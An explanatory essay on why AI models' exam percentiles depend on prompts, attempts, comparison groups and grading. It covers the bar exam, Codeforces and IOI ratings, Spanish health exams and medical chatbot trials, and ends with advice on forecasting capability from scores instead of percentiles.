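GPT-4 answered 70.9% of the bar exam's multiple-choice questions correctly when given a one-line instruction, and 79.5% when the prompt included worked examples. Among first-time takers, those scores are at the 64th and 87th percentiles, although the model, the questions and the comparison group were the same. A model's percentile depends on how people test it, so a careful check can raise the claimed percentile as well as lower it.

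### What the prompt changed

Martínez ran this experiment after reproducing the original testers' multiple-choice score. Their prompts had already given GPT-4 some help by telling it to respond as if it were taking the bar exam and showing it the answer format. For the lower score, he removed this help and wrote only "Please answer the following question" before the question and its options. For the higher score, he kept the best of the original settings and added several sample questions with explained answers. He ran each version five times.

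| Prompt | Accuracy | Scaled score | July takers | First-time takers | First-time takers who passed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One-line instruction | 70.9% | about 150 | 70th | 64th | 48th |
| Original testers' prompts | 75.7% | 158 | 86th | 79th | 69th |
| Worked examples added | 79.5% | about 164 | 95th | 87th | 82nd |

Other changes had no clear effect. Martínez tried five settings of temperature, which controls how random the model's output is, and asked for answers both with and without explanations. Average accuracy stayed between 75.0% and 76.6% in all ten combinations. A developer can therefore truthfully report that a score barely changed across many settings without having tried the settings that affect it.

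The prompt with worked examples is arguably the fairest of the three, because human candidates know the exam's format and have practised on questions with explained answers. OpenAI put worked examples in its own multiple-choice prompts for the other exams, so GPT-4 had less help on the bar exam than on the LSAT or the GRE. If its written score stayed at 140, worked examples would raise its total to 304, at about the 68th percentile of first-time takers instead of the 62nd. The one-line instruction would lower the total to 290, at the 53rd percentile.

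Testers who try dozens of prompts on the exam itself and report the best result will overstate the model's score, because some prompts do well by luck. OpenAI guarded against this on most exams by adjusting its method on one version of the exam and then testing the model once on another version.

### How far a different set of questions could move the score

Even with a fixed prompt, GPT-4 would have scored differently on another bar exam of equal difficulty. The usual measure of this uncertainty is the standard error. For a share *p* of correct answers on *n* questions, it is

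√(*p*(1 − *p*) / *n*)

A score of 75.7% on 200 questions has a standard error of √(0.757 × 0.243 / 200), or about 3 percentage points, which is about five points on the bar exam's scale. One standard error either way gives a scaled score between 153 and 163, or roughly the 70th to the 85th percentile of first-time takers. The conventional 95% range, about two standard errors either way, runs from about the 60th percentile to the 90th.

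Martínez gives a much narrower 95% range for the original testers' result, from 74.2% to 77.1%. The testers had given GPT-4 the same 200 questions 18 times, and his range is almost exactly what the formula gives for 3,600 separate questions. Repeating questions averages out the randomness in the model's answers, but it can't show how the model would do on other questions. His ranges are therefore suitable for comparing prompts on this exam but too narrow for predicting the result of the next exam.

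Luck affects scores more on short exams. The AMC 12, one of the two school mathematics competitions in OpenAI's table, has 25 questions worth six points each. GPT-4 scored 48 without image input and 60 with it, a difference of only two correct answers, but its percentile range rose from 19th–40th to 45th–66th. At 10 correct answers out of 25, the standard error is about 2.4 questions, or 15 points, so the whole improvement could be luck. GPT-4's oddly low score on the AMC 10 could also be luck, because it was 30 points below the AMC 12 score, only about one and a half times the standard error of the difference.

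The AMC 12 also gives 1.5 points for each question left blank. A student who answered ten questions correctly and skipped the other 15 would score 82.5, compared with GPT-4's 60 for ten correct answers. Human contestants learn to skip questions they can't do, but a model can't do this if the tester makes it answer every question.

### How a model gets a Codeforces rating

Programming contests have even fewer problems than the AMC 12, usually between six and ten. Codeforces ranks its users by a rating that builds up over many contests, using a version of the Elo system from chess. The difference between two people's ratings predicts how often one will finish ahead of the other:

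chance that A beats B = 1 / (1 + 10^((*R*<sub>B</sub> − *R*<sub>A</sub>)/400))

Someone rated 400 points above their opponent should win about 91% of the time. Problems have ratings too, and a person rated 2000 has about a 50% chance of solving a problem rated 2000.

A model that has never entered a contest has no rating, so testers estimate one from its results in simulated contests. Suppose 100 people, all rated 1500, enter a contest and ten of them beat the model. The model's estimated rating is the one that gives each person a 10% chance of beating it, which is 1500 + 400 × log₁₀(9), or about 1880. Real contestants have different ratings, so a computer has to search for the model rating that fits the result.

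For GPT-4, OpenAI used ten recent contests with about six problems each and allowed ten attempts per problem. After each simulated contest, it repeatedly adjusted the rating until the rating stopped changing, as if GPT-4 kept entering contests and getting the same result. It simulated each contest 100 times and averaged the final ratings.

GPT-4's rating of 392 is an average of very different results. In about half of the simulations, the models solved nothing, and repeated adjustments reduced their rating to zero. In its best contest, GPT-4's rating was about 1300. A human user who solves nothing in one contest loses only some points, so this method is harsh on a weak model that can still solve some problems. GPT-4 was a poor contest programmer in 2023, but "below 5th percentile" is a less exact measurement than it appears.

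### The dispute over o3's rating of 2727

In December 2024, OpenAI announced a Codeforces rating of 2727 for o3, a model that reasons at length before it answers. That rating would put o3 among the best few hundred competitors on the site. The only detail OpenAI published about its method was that its simulations followed the contest rules closely and allowed ten submissions.

The next day, the Codeforces user raoxj (2024) argued in *Performance Ratings vs Ratings of Solvable Problems for the Recent GPT Models* that the rating might depend mostly on speed. Problems are worth fewer points as a contest goes on. People usually solve problems at the limit of their ability in the second half of the contest and get less than 60% of the points. A model that solved its problems in the first minute could match their total with easier ones. raoxj calculated that in recent top-division contests, such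 a model could reach a rating of 2727 by always solving problems rated 1600 to 1700 and solving those rated 2100 to 2400 between 60% and 80% of the time. One wrong submission per problem would hardly change the result. raoxj still called this extremely impressive, but it is a different skill from solving problems rated 2700.

Two months later, OpenAI's *Competitive Programming with Large Reasoning Models* (2025) described the method and gave o3 a rating of 2724, presumably from the same tests. For each problem o3 solved, OpenAI gave it the median score of the people who solved that problem with the same number of failed attempts, instead of a score based on o3's own speed. Using o3's real speed, with enough computers, would have raised the rating further.

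OpenAI also published the results for every problem in the 12 contests it used, all held after o3's training data ended. Eleven of the problems were rated between 2700 and 2900, and o3 solved eight of them. Under the Elo formula, a person rated 2724 would solve four or five on average. raoxj was right that a high rating can come from speed alone, but o3's rating also reflects its ability to solve hard problems.

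The number of attempts is the more serious difference. For each problem, o3 wrote 1,162 solutions, and OpenAI used a scoring function it had trained for the purpose to choose which ten to submit. Readers can also calculate from OpenAI's figures how o3 would have done on the same 11 problems with less help.

| Solutions submitted | Problems solved, out of 11 |
|---|---|
| One, chosen at random | about 3 on average |
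| Ten, chosen at random | about 6 on average |
| Ten, chosen by the scoring function from 1,162 | 8 |

o3 solved about three more problems with ten submissions than with one, and the scoring function added about two more. Human contestants may also submit several times, so allowing ten submissions isn't unfair in itself. But contestants see only the results of preliminary tests during the contest, while OpenAI counted a problem as solved if any of o3's ten submissions passed the full tests. This may have raised o3's score slightly. OpenAI acknowledges the difference but argues that it matters little in the top division, where the preliminary tests are usually strong.

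The rating is also a poor guide to which problems o3 could solve. It failed a problem rated 2000, for which only one of the 1,162 solutions was correct, but solved one rated 3400.

### How submission rules changed another model's rank

An earlier OpenAI system, o1-ioi, shows the effect of attempts more clearly because it competed in the 2024 International Olympiad in Informatics (IOI), an annual programming contest for secondary-school students. It had the same ten hours and the same limit of 50 submissions per problem as the students. It generated thousands of candidate programs and used a hand-designed procedure to choose which ones to submit.

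| Rule for submitting | Score out of 600 |
|---|---|
| 50 submissions per problem, chosen at random | 156 |
| 50 submissions per problem, chosen by the procedure | 213 |
| 10,000 submissions per problem | 362 |

The official score of 213 put o1-ioi at the 49th percentile of contestants, and a score of 362 would have earned a gold medal. So o1-ioi had written programs good enough for gold, but the selection procedure could not reliably pick them. Selection also raised o1-ioi's rating in the simulated Codeforces contests, from 1807 (93rd percentile) without selection to 2214 (98th) with the full procedure.

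*Humanity's Last Code Exam* (2025) found the same pattern in other models. Gemini 2.5 Pro and OpenAI's o4-mini reached medal-level totals on past olympiads but seldom solved a problem on the first attempt.

### Three attempts to make the ranks comparable

Developers had been simulating contests in their own ways, so several research groups built common tests with human rankings.

| | CodeElo | LiveCodeBench Pro | LiveOIBench |
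|---|---|---|---|
| Problems | 387 from Codeforces | 584 from Codeforces and international contests | 403 from 14 informatics olympiads |
| Attempts per problem | up to 8, with penalties for failures | 1 | 8, with the best one counting |
| Highest-ranked model | o1-mini | o4-mini-high | GPT-5 |
| Rating | 1578 | 2116 | 2414 |
| Percentile | 89th | between 98th and 99th | 82nd |
| Comparison group | Codeforces contestants | Codeforces contestants | olympiad contestants |

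In *CodeElo*, Quan, Yang and colleagues (2025) solved the problem of marking by using a bot to submit the models' programs to Codeforces itself. Codeforces keeps many of its test cases secret, so outsiders who write their own may accept programs that the site would reject. But Quan and colleagues assumed that every model answered within the first minute, so raoxj's objection about speed applies more to their ratings than to o3's.

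They also measured how much luck affects a rating. For most models, ratings from single contests had a standard deviation of 300 to 500 points, because solving one more problem can change a weak contestant's rank a lot. Averaging over 54 contests reduced the error to about 50 points. With only ten contests, as in GPT-4's test, it would have been about 125. Ratings also varied with the type of contest, and o1-mini's was 1197 in contests that included the top division and 1906 in one of the easier divisions.

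The programming language also affected the ratings. Every model that Quan and colleagues tested in both Python and C++ got a higher rating in C++, which runs faster. About 80% of the human submissions they sampled were in C++, but nearly all the models, when free to choose, wrote in Python more than 95% of the time. A tester who doesn't specify the language may therefore penalize a model for a choice that most human contestants avoid.

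Zheng, Cheng and colleagues (2025) gave models a single attempt and no external tools in *LiveCodeBench Pro*. o4-mini-high solved 83% of the easy problems and 53% of the medium ones, but no model solved any problem rated above 3000. They concluded that the best humans were still clearly ahead. Their results are compatible with OpenAI's results for o3, which solved three of the 22 problems in that range. Fewer than 2% of o3's individual solutions to those problems were correct, so it would probably have scored at or near zero with one attempt at each.

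OpenAI had reported ratings above 2700 for o3 and o4-mini with tools, about 600 points higher than o4-mini-high's 2116. Near the top of a ranking, the number of people ahead is more informative than the percentile. A rating of 2116 is in the top 1.5% and 2700 is in the top 0.1%, a gap of only about 1.4 percentage points, but about 15 times as many people are ahead of a competitor at the lower rating.

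*LiveOIBench* (Zou, Xiong and colleagues, 2025) compared models with students in national and international olympiads. GPT-5 beat about 82% of them on average and did well enough for a gold medal in half of the 72 contests. Its rating of 2414 would put it above the 98th percentile on Codeforces. Its percentile is lower among the olympiad students because they are stronger contestants. DeepSeek-R1 also ranked lower in LiveOIBench, at the 42nd percentile compared with the 82nd in LiveCodeBench Pro, even though LiveOIBench allowed more attempts.

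Sources that use Codeforces ratings can give different percentiles for nearly the same rating. OpenAI placed a rating of 808 at the 11th percentile, while Zheng and colleagues placed 804 at about the 29th. The gap may exist because OpenAI refers to a leaderboard of active participants and Zheng and colleagues refer to all human contestants. Ratings are safer to compare across studies than percentiles, if the testers used similar rules.

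### Contest results in 2025 and 2026

At the 2025 International Collegiate Programming Contest (ICPC), the leading contest for university teams, OpenAI's system solved all 12 problems and the best human team solved 11, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI outperforms humans and Google at the world's top collegiate programming contest* (2025). Each human team has three students who share one computer. The result shows that the system could beat every team on that set of problems. The one-problem margin doesn't measure how large its lead is, because the system had no harder problems left to solve.

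A larger margin followed in 2026. Ginsburg (2026), in *Post-Training Language Models for Gold-Medal Performance in Coding Competitions*, reports that a system built on Nemotron-3-Ultra scored 535.4 out of 600 on that year's IOI problems. The best student scored 498.27, and the gold threshold was 361.12. The system worked during the olympiad under the same limits on time, internet access and submissions as the students. Ginsburg believes it is the first AI system to outscore the top contestant on an IOI problem set. So the human lead that Zheng and colleagues described in 2025 had disappeared in at least one major contest about a year later.

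Ginsburg also gives results for a much smaller model on the 2025 problems. The model scored 130 points before special training and 291 after it. With no further training, a procedure that repeatedly generated, tested and revised solutions during the test added 177 points. This raised the score to 468, above the gold threshold of 438.3. Anyone who quotes 468 as the model's score should say that it includes this procedure.

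Test setup still affects how the newest models score outside programming. ARC-AGI-3 tests whether a system can work out the rules of unfamiliar interactive environments. *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) reports that OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra scored 100% on it, but only with a special setup.

### Which conditions matter for which question

The right test conditions depend on the purpose. A contest organiser needs the same rules for everyone, while someone who wants to use the model needs to know how it performs with the prompts, tools and budget they will have.

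| Question | Conditions the test should use |
|---|---|
| Would the model have won the contest? | the contest's own time limit, submission limit, tools and scoring |
| How often will it solve such a problem for an ordinary user? | the user's likely prompt and tools, and one attempt |
| What is the most it can do? | the best available prompts and tools, and many attempts |
| Is it cheaper than a person? | any method, with the cost of every attempt and of checking the answers |

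Time matters most when the contest rewards speed or the user needs a quick answer. NetEase (网易), in *冠军熬到109分钟才过的题，GPT 12分钟交对，Claude先写暴力验自己* (2026), reported that GPT took 12 minutes to correctly solve a problem that a contest's champion had not solved until minute 109. If the champion's time was measured from the start of the contest, it includes work on other problems, so GPT may not have been nine times as fast. A model can also work on every problem at once if its developer has enough computers. For a contest that rewards speed, a developer should therefore report the model's rank both with its real times and with typical human times.

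Extra attempts are most useful when there is a reliable way to tell right answers from wrong ones. Programming contests check submissions automatically, so a model that is right once in ten tries can still solve the problem. A lawyer who receives ten different memos has to read them all and may pick the wrong one. For work without a reliable check, the success rate on a single attempt is the better guide, even if it makes the model look worse than a contest result would.

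For a fair ranking, a model should have the same tools as the human contestants. Contestants can normally run their programs before submitting them, so a model without that ability is at a disadvantage. The IOI restricts web search for students, so it should be restricted for the model too. Limits on running code or searching the web don't matter to someone choosing a model for work unless their workplace has the same limits.

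A result's practical value depends partly on its computing cost, even though that cost doesn't count in a contest. Zheng and colleagues estimate that o4-mini-high costs about ten cents per problem, so 1,162 attempts would cost about $120. A company might pay that for one difficult algorithm, but not for each of the thousands of small changes its programmers make. Smaller increases in spending can also change a rank noticeably. In the same tests, letting Claude 3.7 Sonnet reason at length raised its cost from about five cents per problem to 29 cents and its percentile from the 29th to about the 44th.

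## Asking what the exam rank says about real work

A percentile that passes every check on the comparison group, grading, questions and test conditions still measures only how well a model does on an exam. Even before any model took the bar exam, it was unclear how well the exam measured someone's ability to do a lawyer's work. Martínez points out that it covers general rules instead of the law of any particular state, and that its tasks, especially the multiple-choice questions, don't resemble what practising lawyers do. He worries that if lawyers, judges and people representing themselves in court believe an inflated estimate of a model's ability, they will rely on the model when they shouldn't.

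### Why an exam may predict people's work but not a model's

Construct validity is how well a score measures the ability people take it to measure. The psychologist Samuel Messick identified two main threats to it. A test may leave out too much of the ability, as a written exam leaves out interviewing a client, or its scores may be affected by something other than the ability, such as having seen the questions before.

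Michael Kane, another testing theorist, treated the interpretation of a score as a chain of inferences. A score supports a decision such as hiring someone only if the marks are right, the score holds up on other questions and occasions, and success on the exam carries over to performance outside it. Regrading GPT-4's bar essays would show whether its marks were right, and a new set of questions would show whether its score was stable, but neither would show how well it drafts a contract.

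Researchers can follow human candidates into their jobs to compare their exam scores with their later work. Suppose exam scores and later ratings at work correlate at 0.5 among new doctors. If a doctor scored two standard deviations above average on the exam, the best guess is that their work rating will be one standard deviation above average. The correlation exists partly because a doctor who knows the right dose of a drug has usually also examined patients who needed it.

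A model may know the dose only from text. An employer who uses the 0.5 to predict the model's performance assumes that knowledge and practical skill go together in the model as they do in doctors, and data on doctors can't test that assumption. The prediction could also be too low, because a model that can read a patient's entire medical record in a minute has an advantage at work that an exam of short questions wouldn't measure.

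### Four Spanish exams

Researchers can look for signs of such differences within an exam by comparing which questions people and models get wrong. *Construct Validity of Frontier Large Language Models on 4 Spanish Health Professions* (García-Hidalgo, Carpio-Salmerón and colleagues, 2026) did this for the national exams that rank candidates for specialist training in medicine, nursing, psychology and pharmacy. The January 2026 exams had 839 valid multiple-choice questions in total, each with four options.

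They tested GPT-5.2 at three levels of reasoning effort and three sizes of Claude 4.5. Each of these six answered the questions once with a neutral prompt and once with a prompt that asked for an expert's answer, for 12 configurations in total. The best one answered 795 questions correctly, or 94.8%.

For each question, García-Hidalgo and colleagues compared the share of human candidates who answered correctly with the share of the 12 configurations that did. The rank correlation between the two shares was 0.40, where 1 would mean that the questions had the same order of difficulty for people and models.

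A correlation well below 1 was inevitable because the models made so few mistakes. All 12 configurations were right on 668 of the 828 questions with complete data, so those questions tied for easiest however hard people found them. To find out what correlation to expect, the researchers simulated models that had the same ability as people but more of it. In the simplest version, the chance of a correct answer is

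1 / (1 + *e*<sup>−(*a* − *d*)</sup>)

where *a* is the test taker's ability and *d* is the difficulty of the question, estimated from the human results. Every model gets the same advantage in ability. If that advantage were 3 units, a question that 90% of people answer correctly would be right 99% of the time for a model, one that 50% answer correctly would be right 95% of the time, and one that 20% answer correctly would be right 83% of the time. The models would make few mistakes, but mostly on the questions that people also found hard.

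The researchers chose the advantage that reproduced the models' actual average accuracy and ran the simulation 2,000 times. It predicted a correlation of 0.63, with a likely range of 0.59 to 0.66. The observed correlation of 0.40 is well below that range, so the small number of mistakes alone can't explain it.

### What the gap between 0.40 and 0.63 shows

The result is good evidence that these models don't behave like very strong human candidates. If a student answers the hardest questions correctly, a teacher can usually assume that the student would manage the easier ones. That assumption is riskier for a model, because how hard people find a question is a weaker guide to whether the model will get it wrong.

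The size of the gap is less certain, partly because the researchers supplied images for the 24 medical questions that had them but not for the 34 in nursing and pharmacy. The odds of a correct answer were about a third of those for text questions when the image was supplied, and about a ninth when it was withheld. At least one configuration missed 160 of the 828 questions, and up to 34 of those could be questions whose image the model never received. People saw the images, so these questions would lower the correlation for reasons unrelated to how models think.

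The 12 configurations are also closely related and come from two companies. They made 672 errors, an error rate of about 7%. If those errors had been independent, all 12 would have been right on only about 0.93¹², or 42%, of the questions. The actual figure was 81%, because the errors fell on the same questions. Some overlap is expected because some questions are harder than others, but variants of one model probably also share gaps in knowledge. The panel may therefore provide only as much information as a much smaller number of independent test takers, and a simulation that treats all 12 as independent would predict too high a correlation.

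Simple tricks don't explain the high scores. A program that used only features such as the length and position of the options got 34.4% right, about the same as always choosing the longest option. That is better than guessing but far below 94.8%.

When a model configuration got a question wrong, it chose the most popular wrong answer among people about as often as people who got the question wrong did. So models and people seem to differ more in which questions they get wrong than in which wrong answers they choose.

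The findings of García-Hidalgo and colleagues remove one reason for assuming that a model's score means what a person's would, so anyone who wants to predict its performance at work needs evidence from that work. The findings don't show that the models would treat patients badly, because a system could struggle with different questions than people do and still be an excellent clinician. They also don't make the exams less useful for choosing human trainees. García-Hidalgo and colleagues say that they did not test clinical competence.

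### Easy questions that a model sometimes gets wrong

Work also involves many tasks too easy to appear on a professional exam. Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026), in *Humanity's First Exam*, tested 18 models on 544 such tasks. In one, the model is given a picture of coffee mugs and has to count those at the front with no steam rising from them. In another, it has to name the colour of the third letter of each word in a neon sign.

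Kelly and colleagues tested each model repeatedly on the 544 questions, which form 136 families of four close variants. The five best models answered 96% to 98% of questions correctly on a single try, but on average they got every variant right on every repeat in only 85.8% of families, with individual models ranging from 80.5% to 92.4%. All five could solve every family at least some of the time, so their mistakes came from inconsistency.

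To complete a family, a model must answer correctly on all 16 attempts, four at each of four variants. A model with 97% accuracy that made its mistakes at random would complete only about 61% of families (0.97¹⁶). The actual rate was much higher, so the mistakes must have been concentrated in certain families. This is useful to someone deploying a model, who can test for weak spots and avoid using the model for those tasks.

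An exam percentile hides this kind of unreliability because it is based on a total score, which a mistake on a trivial question lowers as much as a mistake on a very hard one. If one candidate misses the 20 hardest of 200 questions and another misses 20 at random, including several that almost everyone gets right, they have the same percentile, but most employers would rather hire the first. Each question also appears only once, so a candidate who answers it correctly but would get it wrong on the next attempt still receives full marks. And exam writers have little reason to include questions that every candidate can answer, because those questions don't help to rank people.

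The failure rates in *Humanity's First Exam* are probably higher than an ordinary user would see on easy tasks. Each family of questions started from one that at least one of five models got wrong in four attempts, so the test leaves out the many easy tasks that models never fail. Visual perception accounted for 73% of the wrong answers, and giving models more time to reason helped much less there than on text. So the results are more worrying for someone who wants a model to read charts or inspect photographs than for a law firm that wants documents summarized.

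### When members of the public use the model

A model that is able to produce the right answer can also fail to convey it to users. Bean, Payne and colleagues tested this in a randomized trial with 1,298 adults in the UK, published as *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* in Nature Medicine in February 2026.

Three doctors wrote ten scenarios, such as a student who suddenly develops a severe headache at the cinema. For each, they agreed on the best course of action on a five-step scale, from self-care at home to calling an ambulance. Four other doctors listed the conditions that might explain the symptoms. Participants played the patient, chose a course of action and named the conditions they had considered. Some used one of three chatbots, GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+. The control group could use whatever they would normally use at home, and most relied on internet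 search or their own knowledge.

When the researchers gave the chatbots the full scenarios directly, the chatbots named at least one relevant condition in 94.9% of cases and chose the right action in 56.3%. People using the same chatbots named a relevant condition in fewer than 34.5% of cases and chose the right action in fewer than 44.2%. They did no better than the control group at choosing what to do, and the control group's odds of naming a relevant condition were 1.76 times as high as theirs.

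The conversations show where the knowledge was lost.

| Chatbot | Named a relevant condition when given the scenario | Named one in conversation with a participant |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 94.7% | 65.7% |
| Llama 3 | 99.2% | 67.0% |
| Command R+ | 90.8% | 73.2% |

Roughly a quarter of the correct answers were lost because the chatbot never suggested a relevant condition. In 16 of the 30 conversations the researchers read closely, the participant's first message left out information the chatbot needed, and only seven of those participants mentioned further symptoms later. The chatbots also gave inconsistent advice. When two people described the symptoms of a brain haemorrhage in very similar words, one was told to seek emergency care and the other to lie down in a dark room.

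An even larger loss came next, when participants had to decide which suggestions to believe. The chatbots mentioned an average of 2.21 conditions per conversation, of which 34% were correct. Of the conditions that participants put in their final answers, 38.7% were correct, only slightly more than if they had picked suggestions at random.

The models' exam scores did not predict these results. Bean and colleagues gave the three models 236 questions about the same conditions, in the style of medical licensing exams. In several cases, a model scored above 80% on the questions about a condition while fewer than 20% of the people using it got the matching scenario right. Tests with AI-simulated patients weren't much better at predicting the results. The simulated patients named a relevant condition 60.7% of the time, and they did poorly on different scenarios than real people did.

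The trial ran from August to October 2024, and all three models are now old. Newer ones may be better at asking for missing information, which would address the first of the two losses, but it is less clear that they would help people recognize good advice. The participants were not ill, and someone in real pain might describe the symptoms more fully, or might panic and describe them worse. The result is still a strong reason not to use a model's solo score to estimate how much it will help an untrained person, a question that also arises in trials of whether chatbots help novices with biology.

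### When the AI system asks the questions

Microsoft's results suggest the opposite. Its system, MAI-DxO, has to diagnose a patient by asking questions and ordering tests. *Sequential Diagnosis with Language Models* (Nori, Daswani and colleagues, 2025) introduced this benchmark, which uses 304 difficult cases from the New England Journal of Medicine.

Each case begins with two or three sentences about the patient. The doctor or AI system then requests information from a second model, called the gatekeeper, which has the complete case file and reveals only what the request covers. If someone orders a test the real patient never had, the gatekeeper generates a made-up result consistent with the rest of the case. A third model compares the final diagnosis with the published one and scores it from 1 to 5. A score of 4 or 5 counts as correct, because the patient's treatment would be largely the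 same.

This is much closer to a doctor's work than a multiple-choice exam is. The system gets no list of possible diagnoses, and it has to decide which facts matter and when it has enough information to stop. Nori and colleagues also estimated what the visits and tests would cost.

| | Correct diagnoses | Average cost per case |
|---|---|---|
| Physicians | 20% | $2,963 |
| GPT-4o | 49.3% | $2,745 |
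| o3 | 78.6% | $7,850 |
| MAI-DxO, using o3 | 79.9% | $2,397 |
| MAI-DxO, set for highest accuracy | 85.5% | $7,184 |

MAI-DxO has one model play five doctors, including one who challenges the leading diagnosis and one who objects to expensive tests. When that model was o3, most of the lead over physicians came from o3 itself. In its cheaper setting, MAI-DxO was barely more accurate than o3 alone, but it cut costs by more than two-thirds.

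Microsoft published an updated study in Science in October 2026. *의사보다 낫네"…MS, 의학 진단 도구 'MAI-DxO' 공개* (박, 2026), an article from the South Korean news site iNews24, reports that MAI-DxO correctly diagnosed 83% of the journal's cases. General physicians correctly diagnosed 22% without reference materials and 36% with textbooks and internet search. On cases from US emergency departments, MAI-DxO scored 80% and physicians 47%.

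박 calls the system up to 3.7 times as accurate as doctors, which is true only of doctors without references. Reuters' *Microsoft develops AI tool that can diagnose 'sequentially' like a doctor* (2026) describes it as more than twice as accurate, which matches the 36% for doctors with references. The second comparison is fairer because working doctors can look things up. On the emergency cases, which are more typical of hospital work, the ratio falls to 1.7.

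The comparison group was also weaker than the doctors such patients would normally see. Сизов (2026) notes in *Microsoft каже, що їхній штучний інтелект перевершує діагностику лікарів у складних випадках*, on the Ukrainian news site InternetUA, that the physicians were generalists working alone, while cases this hard usually go to specialists or teams. A cardiologist might do far better than 36% on the heart cases. But no single specialist covers all the cases, so the system's breadth is an advantage for a hospital that doesn't know in advance which specialist a patient needs.

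Contamination could have raised the 83%. In the 2025 study, Nori and colleagues held back the 56 newest cases, many of which appeared after the models' training data ended. The best results in 2026 came from GPT-5 and GPT-5.5, whose training data may include more of those cases. Using an AI judge also raises the grading problems described earlier, but when the researchers checked its grades, physicians disagreed on only five of 112 diagnoses and thought the grade was too strict in four of those.

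The gatekeeper is a more serious limitation. It recalls every symptom and answers in clinical language. Physicians who reviewed 508 of its replies flagged only eight as possible problems and found that none revealed the diagnosis. So it releases the case file fairly, but questioning it is far easier than questioning a frightened patient who doesn't know which symptoms matter. This difference is worth taking seriously because the simulated patients in the British trial were a poor guide to real ones.

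### When a high exam rank has carried over

Both experiments tested GPT-4o. It diagnosed more than twice as many hard cases as the physicians did when it worked alone with the gatekeeper, but it didn't help members of the British public who used it. The two tests differ in many ways, but the most likely reason for the different results is that the gatekeeper answered every clear question accurately and nobody in that test had to choose among the model's suggestions.

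Doctors seem to benefit more from a chatbot than the public does, though the evidence is mixed. The Brighter Side's *Chatbots outperform doctors in diagnosing many diseases, study finds* describes a trial in which 46 doctors with a chatbot did as well as the chatbot alone on five cases. The chatbot alone beat another 46 doctors who had only internet search and medical references. But Bean and colleagues cite a study in which doctors with a model did only slightly better at diagnosis than doctors without one, and the model alone beat both groups.

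So far, models with high exam scores have also achieved strong practical results when they received accurate information and were judged on their own answers, but not when an untrained person had to describe the problem and judge the advice. High scores are also a poor guide to performance in work where one mistake on an easy step has serious consequences, especially if the work involves images.

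Even the strong results come from simulations or written cases. According to 박, Microsoft and Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston have begun a study with real patients in the emergency department and elsewhere in the hospital. If the system keeps most of its lead in that study, the result will be a far stronger reason to trust it in practice than its exam scores.

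## Using exam percentiles in a forecast of AI capability

OpenAI reported that GPT-3.5 scored at about the 10th percentile on the bar exam and GPT-4 at about the 90th. If the next model gained another 80 points, it would be at the 170th percentile, which is impossible. Percentiles also distort trends in ways that are harder to notice.

### How percentiles distort a trend

According to Martínez, raising a bar exam score from 280 to 290 moves a candidate from the 41st to the 53rd percentile of first-time takers, but raising it from 360 to 370 moves her only from the 98th to the 99th. The same tables can be used to work out how a model's percentile would change if its score rose by a steady 40 points a year.

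| Year | Score | February takers | July takers | First-time takers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 240 | 17th | 8th | 9th |
| 2 | 280 | 73rd | 48th | 41st |
| 3 | 320 | 98th | 90th | 82nd |
| 4 | 360 | above 99th | above 99th | 98th |

In the February column, progress seems to make a huge leap in the second year and then slow sharply. In the column for first-time takers, it seems to speed up in the third year and slow down in the fourth. The model improved at the same rate throughout, so all of these changes of pace come from the comparison groups.

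Equal differences in percentile don't represent equal differences in score, so it is a mistake to fit a straight line to a series of model percentiles. Thompson (1993), in *GRE Percentile Ranks Cannot Be Added or Averaged*, warned universities that adding or averaging applicants' percentiles gives misleading results for the same reason.

When a developer publishes only percentiles, a forecaster can convert each one to a number of standard deviations from the average, assuming that human scores follow a bell curve. The 10th percentile becomes −1.28, the 50th becomes 0, the 90th becomes 1.28 and the 99th becomes 2.33. The conversion can change which improvement looks larger. From GPT-3.5 to GPT-4, the LSAT percentile rose by 48 points and the GRE Verbal percentile by 36, but the gains were about 1.4 standard deviations on the LSAT and 2.0 on GRE Verbal.

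The conversion is unreliable near the ends of the percentile range, where rounding hides the difference of 0.4 standard deviations between the 98.5th and 99.5th percentiles. It also doesn't correct for a badly chosen comparison group. Scores are better than percentiles whenever they are available.

### The bar exam in score points

GPT-3.5 scored 213 on the bar exam and GPT-4 scored 298, a gain of 85 points. The gain is the same whether the comparison group is February takers, July takers or people who passed. The dispute over the 90th percentile is about how GPT-4 compared with human takers, so it doesn't affect the measured improvement between the models.

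The size of the revision can also be expressed in points. On the bell curve that Martínez estimated for first-time takers, with a mean of 287.6 and a standard deviation of 35.5, the 90th percentile is at

287.6 + 1.28 × 35.5 ≈ 333

GPT-4 scored 35 points below the level needed to outscore 90% of first-time takers. The headline claim therefore overstated GPT-4's position by about two fifths of the 85-point gain from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4. A forecaster who believed the claim would have thought that models had already reached that level. After the revision, the forecaster should expect them to reach it about two fifths of the way to the next model, if the next gain is as large as the last one.

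That assumption is only for illustration, because one gain between two models is weak evidence of how large the next will be. The 35-point gap is also uncertain. The published curve is probably too wide, and a standard deviation of 31 would put the 90th percentile at 327 and reduce the gap to 29 points, about a third of the gain. On the July chart, the 90th percentile is at 320 and the gap is 22 points, about a quarter of the gain.

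Forecasters should predict a later model's score first, then convert it to a percentile. Suppose that in 2023 a forecaster thought GPT-4's successor might gain anywhere from 20 to 85 points. It would then score between 318 and 383, which runs from the 80th percentile of first-time takers to above the 99th. The range of scores is wide, as it should be after a single observed gain, but percentiles hide most of the difference between high scores. Gains of 75 and 85 points would both put the model above the 99th percentile.

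### When a model runs out of questions to get wrong

Score points are also limited, because exams have a maximum score. Two more gains of 85 points would raise GPT-4's bar exam score from 298 to 468, but the maximum is 400. On many exams, the best models now have little room left to gain points.

Jung (2026), in *It takes only minutes for AI tool to ace all English, math*, describes a reporter's test of Claude Opus 5.5 on South Korea's university entrance exam, held that November. The model answered all 74 questions correctly, 28 in English reading and 46 in mathematics. The prompt asked it only to solve the questions and give the answers, and the model estimated afterwards that this took less than five minutes.

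A perfect score gives only a rough lower limit on how good a model is. A model that gets 98% of such questions right has about a 22% chance of getting all 74 right (0.98⁷⁴), and one that gets 96% right has about a 5% chance. The result is therefore compatible with any accuracy from about 96% to 100%. A much better model next year could at most match this score, so comparing the two scores would not show the improvement.

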